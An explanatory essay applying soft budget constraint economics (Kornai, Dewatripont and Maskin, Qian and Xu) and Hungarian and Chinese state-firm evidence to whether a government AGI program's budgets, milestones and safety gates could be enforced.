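# Soft budget constraints and whether a government AGI program could be told no

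## What a soft budget constraint is and what a government AGI program would be

A soft budget constraint is a spending limit that the recipient expects the funder to lift after an overrun or failure. The US Congress lifted a spending limit after an overrun on the James Webb Space Telescope. In 2011, with the telescope years late and billions of dollars over its early estimates, Congress capped its development cost at $8 billion. In June 2018 NASA reported that it would need about $8.8 billion. Congress complained but raised the cap to that figure in early 2019, and NASA launched the telescope in December 2021. By 2018 NASA had built most of the hardware, so refusing the last $800 million would have meant discarding a nearly finished observatory. It is much harder to establish whether the telescope's managers had counted on this in 2011, because such expectations usually leave no public record.

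Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Private companies lead the work towards it, but an official US commission has urged the government to take it on as a national project. The managers of such a project might come to expect the treatment Webb received. They might also expect leniency on the tests meant to stop the work if it becomes dangerous, which is a more serious matter than money.

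### Kornai's concept

The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea to explain why socialist economies were always short of goods. In *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems* (1979), he observed that a capitalist firm normally stops expanding when it runs out of customers or cash. Lack of money seldom stopped a state-owned firm in a socialist economy, which expanded until it ran out of steel, workers or machines. *Economics of Shortage* (1980) built a theory of the socialist economy on that observation, and *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986) extended the argument to rescues in market economies.

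The phrase "budget constraint" comes from the theory of the household, which cannot spend more than it has. For a firm, the hard version is S ≤ M + R, where S is planned spending, M is cash in hand and R is expected revenue. The soft version is S ≤ M + R + A, where A is the help the manager expects if the money runs out. A manager who has 60 million in cash, expects 40 million in sales and counts on another 20 million from the ministry will plan to spend 120 million, so the plan includes a 20 million overrun from the start.

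Kornai's argument depends on the soft budget constraint being an expectation of rescue, which changes what managers do even if no rescue ever happens. A manager who expects help has less reason to care what inputs cost, asks for more investment than the firm could ever repay, and learns that lobbying the ministry may earn more than improving production. A soft constraint therefore costs more than the bailouts themselves, because it also leads to careless spending by firms that never need one.

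Kornai listed four usual channels for the help. The state can pay a subsidy, whose size the firm can bargain over. It can grant tax relief or let the firm pay its taxes late. A bank can lend on easy terms to a firm that is unlikely to repay. Where officials control prices, they can let a product's price cover whatever the firm spent making it. Each channel has a plausible counterpart in an AGI program: a supplementary appropriation, a tax exemption for data centers, a government loan guarantee, and a cost-reimbursement contract, under which the government pays a contractor's allowable costs plus a fee. The last is perhaps the least conspicuous, because the government has agreed in advance that the price will follow the cost, up to a ceiling the two sides can renegotiate.

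One part of the theory is harder to apply to an AGI program. Kornai thought that managers learn to expect bailouts from what has happened to many firms like theirs over many years, not from a single rescue. A country would probably have only one AGI program, so its managers would have to guess whether they would be bailed out from how the government had treated other prestigious projects and how often their political sponsors said that the country must not lose. Later economists turned Kornai's observation into formal models of why a funder gives in.

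### Money limits, milestones and safety gates

Budgets, milestones and safety gates can all restrain a large program. A milestone is a planned point at which the program must show results before it receives the next stage of funding or approval. A safety gate is a test or review that can halt work until a stated safety condition is met. These limits fail in different ways, though discussions of "accountability" tend to treat them as one. A budget goes soft when the funder provides refinancing, meaning new money after the first budget is spent. A milestone goes soft when officials move the date or accept weaker results. A safety gate goes soft when it is waived, the test is made easier, or a failed test is judged not to apply.

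Any of the three can be soft while the others are hard. Webb is a case of soft money and a soft schedule alongside a hard test. In the spring of 2018 engineers found that screws and washers had come off the cover of the telescope's sunshield during acoustic testing, which imitates the noise of a launch. NASA and its main contractor, Northrop Grumman, stopped to repair it. That was one of several faults behind the delay, and the delay cost money. (A telescope that fails in orbit is a lost investment and no danger to the public, so this was a technical test more than a safety gate, but it worked in the same way.)

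If a government will pay any price to finish before a rival, its budget is soft but its deadline is hard, and testing is the obvious place to save time. Fixing the budget as well may make this worse, because a manager who can neither spend more nor finish later can only cut the scope of the work or the quality of the checks. So a hard budget constraint does not by itself make an AGI program safer, and generous refinancing could even help, by paying staff to wait while researchers investigate a failed test. But a soft budget removes an ordinary reason for stopping, one that applies whether or not anybody has noticed a danger.

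Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives the fullest treatment of what safety gates would look like in such a program in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which drew on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. She proposed risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or the leadership could start. At formal checkpoints, the project would have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the next stage is safe enough to begin. A board of technical experts would have authority from Congress to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model.

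A threshold stops work only if somebody detects a dangerous capability, whereas a checkpoint stops work unless somebody has made the case for continuing. The checkpoint is stricter on paper because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But if reviewers know that the project will continue regardless, they may begin to accept weak arguments, and the checkpoint can soften without anyone overruling them. The developers would learn from this, as Kornai's managers did, and put less effort into the next safety case.

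Reporting rules are weaker than either. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted technical teams to report at regular intervals, at set increases in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for a pause. At the time of her report, OpenAI's framework called for evaluations at every doubling of "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Such rules determine when somebody looks at the model, but they become a safety gate only if that person, or someone who receives the report, can stop the work.

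### Forms that a government program could take

In a government AGI program, the state funds and directs a national effort to build AGI, in its own laboratories or through contractors. A research grant to a university or a ministry's subscription to a commercial model uses public money but does not qualify, because someone else directs the work.

The simplest form of a government AGI program is a state laboratory, with public employees, public buildings and a line in the national budget. It cannot go bankrupt in the ordinary sense and has no customers to lose. Only the officials and legislators who fund it can close it, and some of them will have staked their reputations on opening it.

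In a contractor-run project, the state sets the goal and companies do the work. A contractor has shareholders and usually other revenue, and the government can take its business to a competitor. But the strength of that threat depends on how capable the competitor is, and very few companies can train the most capable models.

The remaining possibility is a merger of private laboratories under state direction. This is close to the scenario Hastings-Woodhouse analyzed, in which the US government centralizes AGI development in a single project under its direct control. She took no position on whether it was likely or desirable. The government might not need to buy or seize anything, although some proposals would have it nationalize AI companies or take shares in them. The Defense Production Act lets the President direct private industry for national defense, including by compelling companies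 to accept certain contracts and by controlling the distribution of essential materials and services. By directing scarce computing power to the project, the government could in effect prevent anyone else from training a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

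The merger seems the most exposed of these forms to a soft budget constraint because it would remove the alternative supplier. The government would lose its best means of judging whether the project's costs and delays were reasonable, which is comparison with another supplier, and it would have nobody to replace the project with if it suspected waste.

The best-known official call for such a program came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. Its annual report recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse cited this passage as a sign of growing government interest. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding for leading AI, cloud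 and data center companies, and to give AI-related items the highest priority rating in defense procurement. In the terms used above, this was a contractor-run project. The recommendation contained no spending ceiling and no condition under which work should stop. Those omissions are unsurprising in a short recommendation, but the emphasis on a race suggests that its sponsors would be least willing to see a stopping condition enforced.

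### What governments had announced by December 2026

No government appears to have publicly announced a program that fits the definition, though a secret one could exist. Several large state programs do involve AI, and some have names that make them easy to mistake for AGI programs.

The largest American candidate is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as a science initiative uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. It had no defined budget at first. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that on July 22, 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to it and selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges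 $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies and will pay for research awards, scientific datasets and research facilities. Also on July 22, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

Officials have compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to problems in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. It can succeed by using models trained by others to produce a better reactor design or a new material, whereas an AGI program must produce the general system itself. The distinction is not absolute, because the mission's organizers want AI to propose hypotheses, design experiments and operate laboratory equipment,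 and the government could later use the same supercomputers and datasets to train a general model. Still, Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, correctly says that the aim is not to train a bigger chatbot.

The mission's finances also differ greatly from a crash program's. By Huxiu's count, universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4. Even if the whole $5 billion went to these projects, they would average about $18 million each. The same article describes a system that drops weak projects after short trial periods, as venture capitalists do, and reports that some scientists fear this will hurt long-term basic research. If the Energy Department does run the mission that way, most of the projects will face a fairly hard budget constraint, because officials can let one project in 278 fail without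 much embarrassment.

US government terminology can be misleading here. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In federal documents since then, "Super Intelligence" does not necessarily mean a system more capable than humans. The "Super Intelligence Force" of October 2026 is not an AGI program either. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), Trump gave it the job of coordinating federal efforts to keep the country in the lead. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has four leaders but no statutory authority and no budget. It therefore has no money of its own to overspend.

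China's plans for 2026 to 2030 treat AI as one priority among many. The science ministry's program lists it alongside quantum technology, integrated circuits, nuclear fusion and deep-space exploration, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy Targeting AI, Quantum Tech* (2026). The industry ministry has concentrated on technical standards and the use of AI in manufacturing, as officials explained in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and on the country's already very large computing capacity. An explicit AGI research plan, "Touch High", appeared in July 2026, but it came from the founder of the company Zhipu, in a letter to employees covered in TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026).

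The European Union is paying mostly for infrastructure. In July 2026 it offered €10 billion towards seven "gigafactories", data centers with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*).

A newer European venture comes closer to the definition than anything else on this list. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will work on frontier models with initial funding of over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on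 AI frontier research lab*. It will be a nonprofit. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). With that much private money, it is more a joint venture than a state program, and a frontier laboratory need not aim for AGI. It is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027, so its sponsors have not yet had to decide what to do about an overrun.

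## Why a funder keeps paying for a project it would not have started

When a program overruns, its sponsors cannot recover the money they have already spent, which economists call a sunk cost. They can only compare the cost of finishing with the value of the finished program. Once a project is half built, finishing it may easily be worth the remaining cost, even if starting it was a bad idea.

A funder who foresees this can threaten at the start to cut the project off. But the managers have little reason to believe the threat if carrying it out would later hurt the funder. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001), a survey of the field, described this commitment problem as the mainstream explanation of soft budget constraints.

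### Fast and slow projects

Kornai had shown how the expectation of rescue affects managers, but he said less about why a funder would keep rescuing them. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, offered an explanation that applies even to a funder who cares only about profit.

In their model, an entrepreneur has a project and a bank has the money. Every project uses one unit of capital per period. A fast project finishes in one period and makes a profit, while a slow one needs a second period and a second unit, and loses money overall. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after lending the first unit, and an unfinished project is worth nothing to the bank. The entrepreneur also gets a private benefit that the bank cannot take from her, such as a better reputation. This benefit is positive if she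 finishes and negative if the bank stops her halfway, because her effort has then produced nothing.

The bank will refinance a slow project if π > −1, where π is the project's total net return after both units of capital and the cost of supervising the entrepreneur, and −1 is the bank's net return if it stops. The model contains only inequalities, but suppose a finished slow project brings in 1.4 after supervision costs. Since the project costs 2 in total, finishing it loses 0.6, whereas stopping halfway loses 1, so the bank pays for the second half. It would do the same for any return between 1 and 2, which is too low to justify starting the project but high enough to justify finishing it.

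Entrepreneurs with slow projects can work this out too, so they apply. If the bank funds six fast projects that gain 0.5 each and four slow ones that lose 0.6 each, it earns 0.6 in all. If it could commit to refusing the second unit, the slow applicants would stay away and it would earn 3. The gain comes entirely from keeping them away, because once the four slow projects are under way, stopping them all would lose 4, while finishing them would lose only 2.4.

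The threat to end funding therefore works only if applicants fear it. Dewatripont and Maskin noted that if entrepreneurs benefit even from an unfinished project, they will apply whatever the bank threatens. The managers of a national AI program might well be in that position, since a few years in charge of the country's largest computers would help their careers even if Congress then closed the program.

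A funder with many projects might escape the problem by building a reputation for stopping slow ones. In the example, stopping a slow project costs the bank 0.4 more than finishing it, but each slow applicant this deters saves the bank 0.6, so deterring even one would more than cover the loss. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, acknowledged that the models assume reputation fails and don't explain why. This gap in the theory may matter less than usual for an AGI program, because a country with only one such program has no later applicants to deter.

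### Dividing the money between funders

Now suppose there are two banks with one unit of capital each. The first cannot pay for the second period, so an entrepreneur with a slow project has to persuade the second bank to lend. The second bank is less willing to lend than a single bank would be, because the 1.4 that one more unit brings in depends on how carefully the first bank has supervised the project, and the second bank cannot observe that.

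Suppose a slow project is worth 3.5 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A single bank can raise the chance of success to 80 percent by spending 1.4 on supervision. The expected return is then 2.8, or 1.4 after supervision, as before. A second bank that expects an 80 percent chance of success will ask for 1.25 of the 3.5 to get its unit back on average. That leaves the first bank only 2.25 from a success and less reason to supervise. If the cost of supervision rises with the square of the chance of success, the first bank will now aim for about 51 percent. The second bank will anticipate this and ask for about 1.94, and the first will supervise even less. Two rounds later the second bank wants more than the whole 3.5, so no deal is possible.

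The entrepreneur can foresee this too, so she never applies. The refusal is believable only because two banks are worse than one at finishing a slow project. Dewatripont and Maskin also mentioned a simpler version, in which a rescue becomes harder to arrange as more parties have to agree to it.

In the model, the outcome depends on how much spare money the first funder has, and a government that can print money has as much as it wants. Two agencies that draw on the same treasury therefore count as one funder. If the Energy and Defense departments shared the cost of an AGI program, that would add little discipline as long as the same Congress could top up either budget. The European Future AI Initiative, with seven governments and a group of private partners, looks more like the two-bank case, provided that none of them would cover another's share.

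Competition among the firms doing the work does not make up for having a single funder. Maskin and Xu concluded that introducing product competition between state-owned firms would leave their budgets soft if one central source still financed them all.

### Research projects and screening in advance

At first, not even the innovator knows what a research project will cost. *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) models this situation. All projects go through a research stage, during which the innovator learns whether the project is low-cost or high-cost. The funder learns this only at the end of the development stage, when a low-cost project is complete and a high-cost one needs another round of funding.

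Suppose research costs 1, development costs 3, and the finished product has an expected value of 5. A low-cost project gains 1. A high-cost project needs another 3, so it costs 7 in total and loses 2. But by the time the innovator asks for the last 3, the funder has already spent 4. Spending 3 more to get a product worth 5 gains 2, so the funder pays and expects to lose 2 overall instead of 4.

The funder learns too late that a project is high-cost. When the innovator first discovers this, only 1 has been spent, and it would take another 6 to make something worth 5. A funder who knew this would stop the project, and so would an innovator who expected a refusal later, and the loss would be 1 instead of 2. If six projects in a group of ten are low-cost, a funder able to refuse the last payment gains 2 overall, while one who cannot refuse loses 2 and would do better not to fund the group at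 all.

A funder in that position has to choose more carefully at the start. It can consult experts and committees, but this costs money and delays good projects along with bad ones, and committees reject some promising ideas by mistake. Qian and Xu found that soft budgets do more harm when prior knowledge is worse. They also do more harm when the research stage is cheaper, because that is when a funder gains most from trying many ideas and dropping most of them. Qian and Xu argued that centralized economies may run fewer projects in parallel for the same reason.

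They used this to explain why the Soviet Union did well in aerospace but badly in computing. Aerospace engineers understood the relevant physics from the outset, so a committee could judge a proposal on paper, whereas the science of computing was still new when the first machines were built. The theory fits, but a contrast between a few industries is weak evidence, and Soviet computing had other problems, including Western export controls and a decision to copy IBM's machines. AGI research seems closer to computing than to aerospace. A committee of experts in 2015 probably would not have staked a national budget on language models.

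### Several financiers and the evidence from drug research

Dewatripont and Maskin's second bank lacks information about supervision. Haizhou Huang and Chenggang Xu's *Soft budget constraint and the optimal choices of research and development projects financing* (1998) considers partners who invest together from the start and who each know something the other does not. If the project runs into trouble, they must agree on how to fix it, and each has a reason to mislead the other.

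*Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the argument with an imaginary gene therapy for heart disease. A drug company that knows how strong demand will be partners with a venture capitalist who knows what the therapy will cost to produce. The project fails in its first form. For another 109 units of money, the partners can either combine the therapy with conventional technology or keep the pure therapy and aim it at fewer diseases.

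In the example, the narrower drug is the better choice. It brings in 110 if demand is fairly good and 112 if demand is very good, compared with 80 or 88 for the mixed version. But when demand is very good, the drug company's share is 48 from the mixed version and 47 from the narrower one, so it has a reason to understate demand and get the partners to pick the mixed version. Guo and colleagues proved that under these conditions no scheme of payments between the partners can both get the company to report demand truthfully and lead to the right choice. Choosing partly at random does not help, because picking the narrower drug 70 percent of the time brings in about 101 or 105 on average, less than the 109 it costs. So the partners give up, whereas a single owner who knew everything would carry on and gain 1 or 3.

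The mechanism depends to some extent on that margin being thin. If the right choice brought in 300, even a random choice might be worth making, and the partners would probably refinance. The argument is therefore more convincing for projects that are barely worth rescuing than for projects with an enormous prize at the end, which is how advocates describe a national AGI program.

The same researchers looked for evidence in 271 drug companies that each won US approval between 1998 and 2018 for at least one new molecular entity, a drug that is not a variant of an existing substance. For each year, they counted the research alliances a company had formed with outside firms five to ten years earlier. Ten more alliances were associated with a 1.9 percent higher probability of winning an approval that year, and with 0.16 more approved drugs. The second figure fell to 0.06 among publicly listed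 companies, where the researchers could also control for size, profitability and research spending.

This result is consistent with the theory but does not test its central claim, because the researchers did not measure how many projects the alliances stopped. A company with more alliances makes more attempts, which would produce more drugs even if none were stopped. Outside partners are also expensive to monitor and may know less than the people they fund. Guo and colleagues concluded that a company does better to keep a fairly predictable project in-house.

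### Political motives and the pull of sunk costs

The funders in these models want only money. Governments also care about jobs, prestige and votes, and the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1994) argued that a government bails out a firm when letting it fail would do too much political damage. Maskin and Xu showed that the two-period model can easily include such motives. Suppose a slow project needs another 1 to finish and would return only 0.8. A bank would refuse, but a government that valued the jobs at 0.3 would count the project as worth 1.1 and pay. Dewatripont and Maskin concluded that a public-spirited funder, who counts other people's benefits as well as its own, refinances more readily than one who counts only its own.

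Rescue is even easier if the managers have a vote. In a model by the economist David Li, which Maskin summarized, the project gets the money if either the funder or the entrepreneur favors it. The funder could pay the entrepreneur to give up, but stopping the project that returns 0.8 would save the funder only 0.2, and the entrepreneur may well want more than that to abandon her work.

A sole supplier can also gain by staying inefficient. In a model by Ilya Segal, a monopolist can make an investment that would make it profitable, or skip the investment and run at a loss. Suppose it would earn 1 by investing and lose 1 otherwise, but the government values its output enough to pay up to 5 to keep it running. If the monopolist can bargain for half of that, it gets a subsidy of 2.5, which leaves it with 1.5 after its loss, so it is better off not investing. Segal's remedy was more suppliers,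 because a firm that might not get the subsidy will prefer the sure profit. Merging AI laboratories into one national project would remove that remedy.

It matters for policy which of these explanations is right. A funder with a commitment problem would welcome a law that stopped it from continuing to fund the project. A politician who wants the jobs or the prestige would vote against the law or look for a way around it.

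The reasoning so far involves no mistake about sunk costs, but people often make one. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine that they ran a company whose radar-evading plane was 90 percent complete when a competitor brought out a better one. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last tenth of the budget to finish it. When another group read about an employee who proposed starting such a plane with the competitor already ahead, only 10 of 60 would fund it. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland (1993) later varied the money spent and the degree of completion separately, and found that completion mattered more, so people may care more about finishing a project than about what they have already spent on it.

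In an experiment by Barry Staw (1976), business students who had chosen to back a division that then did badly gave it more money afterwards than students who had inherited the choice from someone else. An official who keeps funding a failing project need not be irrational, at least from their own point of view. Maskin and Xu described a model by Janet Mitchell in which bank managers keep lending to failing firms because closing them would publicly reveal the managers' poor judgment.

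In a real program, these motives are hard to separate from a calculation of the remaining costs and benefits. Congress's decision to raise the Webb telescope's cap looks foolish if judged by the total cost but sensible if judged by the work that remained. A government can reduce the tendency Staw found by replacing the officials who approved a program, but their successors would still face the same remaining costs and benefits.

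### The same arithmetic at a safety gate

A safety gate can require a funder to give up the last stage of a project for a reason other than cost. The following illustration uses invented numbers to extend Qian and Xu's model to that case. None of the economists above proposed this extension.

At the last stage of the high-cost project, the funder can spend another 3 to get something worth 5. If finishing also risks an accident, the expected harm is the probability of the accident multiplied by its damage, in the same units as the money. Finishing then gains 2 minus the expected harm, and stopping gains nothing, so the funder stops only if the expected harm exceeds 2. If the funder also believes that stopping would let a rival win, and that it would suffer a loss of 4 as a result, it stops only if the expected harm exceeds 6.

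The thresholds are lower earlier in the project, assuming that the funder already knows the project is high-cost:

| Point of decision | Cost still to pay | Gain from going on, before harm | Expected harm needed to stop | The same, if a rival's win would cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before research | 7 | −2 | None | More than 2 |
| Before development | 6 | −1 | None | More than 3 |
| Before the last stage | 3 | 2 | More than 2 | More than 6 |

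The same danger might therefore stop the project early on but not near the end. This is a problem for AI because developers can test a model for dangerous capabilities only after at least partly training it. A review before training could stop the project over a smaller danger, but it has to predict what the model will be able to do, and such advance screening works badly when prior knowledge is poor.

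The last column also bears on the race argument. If a rival's win would mean a loss of 4, then a project that loses 2 was worth starting, and paying to finish it is not a soft budget constraint in Dewatripont and Maskin's sense, because the funder would have approved the whole cost in advance. A critic of such a program would have to dispute the 4, since the spending is justified if that figure is right.

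Small disagreements about risk can decide the outcome. A 1 percent chance of damage worth 500 is an expected harm of 5, which is enough to stop the project if there is no rival but not if there is one. If the program's own staff put the chance at 0.3 percent, the expected harm falls to 1.5 and the project goes ahead with or without a rival. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented accident that precisely, and the people best placed to try may be those who most want to finish the project.

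The example assumes that the funder bears all of the harm. If half of it would fall on other countries and the funder ignores that half, the total harm needed to stop the project doubles, to 4 without a rival and 12 with one. The example also assumes that finishing would certainly prevent the rival's win. If stopping would raise the rival's chance of winning by only half, the 4 becomes 2 and the threshold drops from 6 to 4. The rival's behavior is fixed here, whereas in models of an AGI race the rival can respond.

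Most importantly, the funder in the example can only finish the project or stop for good, while real safety gates often lead to a pause and a repair. If spending another 1 would remove the danger, a funder without a rival would pay for the repair whenever the expected harm exceeded 1, but would abandon the project only if it exceeded 2. So a gate that requires a repair is easier to enforce than one that requires cancellation.

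### The case for patient funding

Hard budgets also end good projects. Dewatripont and Maskin added a third kind of project to their model, which takes two periods and makes a very large profit. Halfway through, a funder cannot tell it from a slow project that will lose money. Capable entrepreneurs can choose between this project and a fast one with a modest profit, while the others have only the slow, money-losing kind.

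Suppose that nine entrepreneurs in ten are capable, that a fast project gains 0.5, and that the very profitable project costs 2 and returns 4. If funders refuse all second payments, the nine capable entrepreneurs choose fast projects and the total gain is 4.5. If funders are patient, the nine gain 2 each and the tenth loses at most 2, so the total gain is at least 16 and patience is worthwhile despite the occasional bad project. Patience stops being worthwhile if too few entrepreneurs are capable. If only five in ten are capable and the bad projects lose everything, the total gain is zero with patience and 2.5 with refusal.

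Either outcome can sustain itself. If funders expect any project that asks for more money to be bad, capable people avoid long projects, and the expectation proves correct. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might explain why American and British companies seemed more short-sighted than German and Japanese ones, which relied more on large banks. The Japanese example has since become less persuasive. By 2001, Maskin and Xu were reporting that the cost of rescuing Japan's banks had reached 30 percent of GDP.

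A government can even have a reason to soften the budget constraint deliberately, by finishing a few projects it knows are losing money. In a model by Chong-En Bai and Yijiang Wang, which Maskin and Xu also covered, a government relies on an agency to screen projects and cannot see how hard the agency works. Requiring the agency to complete some of its unprofitable projects hurts a careless agency more than a diligent one, and so encourages better screening.

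An AGI program might look like a failure for years before it worked, so its managers could reasonably ask for patience. But they would also have every reason to ask for it if the program were failing. Strict funding could crowd out safety research, because managers who must show results by the end of each funding period will tend to choose work that produces them quickly. That is likely to mean building a more capable model rather than slowly investigating whether the last one was safe.

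## State-owned firms in Hungary and China

Hungary was a good place to test Kornai's theory because its government officially stopped running firms by command in 1968, when it abolished most compulsory production targets and told state firms to pursue profit instead. If the ministries had meant this, firms that kept losing money should have shrunk or closed.

### How Hungary leveled profits

Kornai and the economist Ágnes Matits examined the balance sheets of all Hungary's state-owned firms from 1975 to 1980, when there were 1,636 of them in the final year. They calculated each firm's "original profit", which is what it would have earned that year without taxes or subsidies. They compared this with what the firm had left after all taxes and subsidies, and divided both figures by the firm's assets so that they could compare large and small firms.

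In 1980 the correlation between the two figures was only 0.22 for the whole economy, where 1 would be a perfect match, and about zero in industry. Redistribution cut the share of firms making a loss from 24 percent to 0.18 percent, or three firms. The state also took most of the best performers' gains, so the number of firms earning more than 30 percent on their assets fell from 168 to 8. Kornai later compared the system to an insurance contract under which the state covered a firm's losses in full.

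A manager who turned a loss into a profit could therefore expect smaller subsidies and higher taxes. The firm would not grow faster either, because firms' original profitability had almost no correlation with their investment over the next five years. Workers received "profit shares" even at loss-making firms, and in practice these shares followed wages. Kornai and Matits concluded that a firm gained more from good connections with the authorities than from making products that customers liked.

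The ministries did close some firms, but evidently seldom because the firms were losing money. About 6.5 percent of firms disappeared through liquidation or merger in five years, although more than 20 percent had a persistent original loss. Those that disappeared were usually more profitable than the survivors. In light industry in 1978, firms about to disappear had an average original return of 21.5 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for the survivors.

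These figures are less conclusive about waste. Officials controlled many prices, so a well-run firm could make an original loss because the state had set its price too low, and Kornai and Matits did not treat original profit as a measure of efficiency. State farms were an exception. Their profits before and after redistribution had a correlation of 0.73 in 1980, even though the state owned them too. Kornai and Matits suggested that the farms, and the officials who dealt with them, had partly adapted to the surrounding cooperatives and private plots, where profit mattered.

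### Reform without a new source of money

Kornai and Matits had expected the 1968 reform to harden budgets at least somewhat, and were surprised to find no sign that it had. The reform had changed managers' instructions but not the source of their money. Firms still borrowed from the National Bank of Hungary, which could legally seize pledged assets when they failed to repay. The bank had little reason to do so, since it could not run out of domestic money and the authorities often had other reasons for keeping the debtor open. The commitment model predicts this result when reforms leave central financing in place, and Maskin and Xu cited Hungary as an example.

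After communism, Hungary was briefly very strict with indebted firms. From January 1992, the law required managers to file for bankruptcy if a debt was more than 90 days overdue, and thousands of firms filed that year. The rule was effective because managers had no official to lobby, but it also forced firms that might have recovered to file. Parliament removed the automatic requirement in 1993.

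### China's pilot firms and the losses that followed

China also began by giving managers better incentives while the state continued to finance their firms. *Incentives, Policy Burdens and Supervision Intensity* (Hu, Lin and Yan, 2021) describes how Sichuan province let six state firms keep part of their profits in October 1978 and soon extended the experiment to more than a hundred. In the first half of 1979, profits rose 26 percent at 84 of the pilot firms, compared with 17 percent across the province's industry. In July, the central government decided to extend the scheme nationwide.

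Later results were disappointing. Theodore Groves and colleagues (1994) surveyed 769 state firms and found that productivity rose by about 4.5 percent a year in the 1980s, but profits did not rise and subsidies did not fall. Managers underreported profits and spent the difference on bonuses and perks. Hu and colleagues think the pilots had done better because officials could watch a hundred firms closely but not tens of thousands. This is plausible, though they acknowledged that officials may have chosen better firms for the pilots. The pilot results also covered only half a year of profits, which is not much evidence.

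China's government also replaced grants from the budget with bank loans. Having to repay a loan should impose more discipline on a firm than a grant does, but the state owned the banks, and local officials pressed them to lend to failing firms so that workers would be paid. Bankers called these "stability and unity loans". Losses at unprofitable firms rose sharply from the late 1980s, but from 1991 to 1995 only 0.9 percent of state-owned industrial firms closed each year, compared with 13.2 percent of private ones, according to Hsieh and Song (2015), in *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small*. The banks bore much of the cost. In 1998 the government put 270 billion yuan of new capital into the four largest banks, and from 1999 it moved about 1.4 trillion yuan of their bad loans to special companies.

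### The closures after 1997

China's Communist Party endorsed a different approach at its 1997 congress and formally announced it in 1999. The state would merge its large firms into conglomerates and close or sell the small ones, a policy known by the slogan "Grasp the large, let go of the small," which Hsieh and Song used as their title.

Hsieh and Song followed about 50,700 Chinese state-owned industrial firms from 1998. By 2007, roughly 38,100 had closed, 5,000 had been privatized and 7,600 were still state-owned. The closure rate had risen to 13.2 percent a year, slightly above the rate for private firms, and it exceeded 30 percent among the smallest tenth of state firms. The firms that closed had employed 15 million people in 1998. Employment in all state-owned units, which include government offices, fell from about 113 million in 1995 to about 69 million in 2003, partly because firms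 changed their legal form.

Some of the firms closed only on paper. When the steelmaker Baoshan closed in 2000, a new state-controlled company took over its assets. Hsieh and Song matched names, addresses and telephone numbers to catch such cases, but probably missed some. Still, officials in China mostly closed the weaker firms, a very different pattern from Hungary's. In 1998 the firms that later closed produced about a third as much per worker as the private firms that survived, while the firms the state kept produced about 60 percent as much.

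Hsieh and Song estimated that closing and privatizing state firms accounted for only about 3 percent of China's industrial growth from 1998 to 2007, while reorganizing the remaining state firms and creating new ones accounted for 21 percent. This fits Kornai's theory, in which a hard budget constraint works mainly by changing the behavior of firms that never fail. However, Hsieh and Song did not measure how much of the remaining firms' improvement came from fear of closure.

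### Why officials could refuse

Local governments in China owned most of the small firms and could not print money. Maskin and Xu reported an argument by Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu that this gave the country something like the hard budgets of a market economy. In a related model by Qian and Gérard Roland, local governments also compete for outside investment, which gives them more reason to spend money on a road or a power line than on rescuing a firm.

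Suppose 10 million yuan could either rescue a factory, with a benefit worth 12 million, or build a road worth 11 million to the country as a whole. A national government would rescue the factory. But the road also draws investors away from the next county, so it is worth 14 million to the county that builds it. A county government would therefore build the road and let the factory fail. A manager who expects this will reorganize the factory before it runs out of money.

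Chinese counties competed with each other by building roads, which discouraged them from rescuing firms because a rescue used up money they needed for the roads. Competition between governments might have the opposite effect on an AGI program. Governments in an AGI race would be competing through the program itself, so a rival's progress would be a reason to give the program more money.

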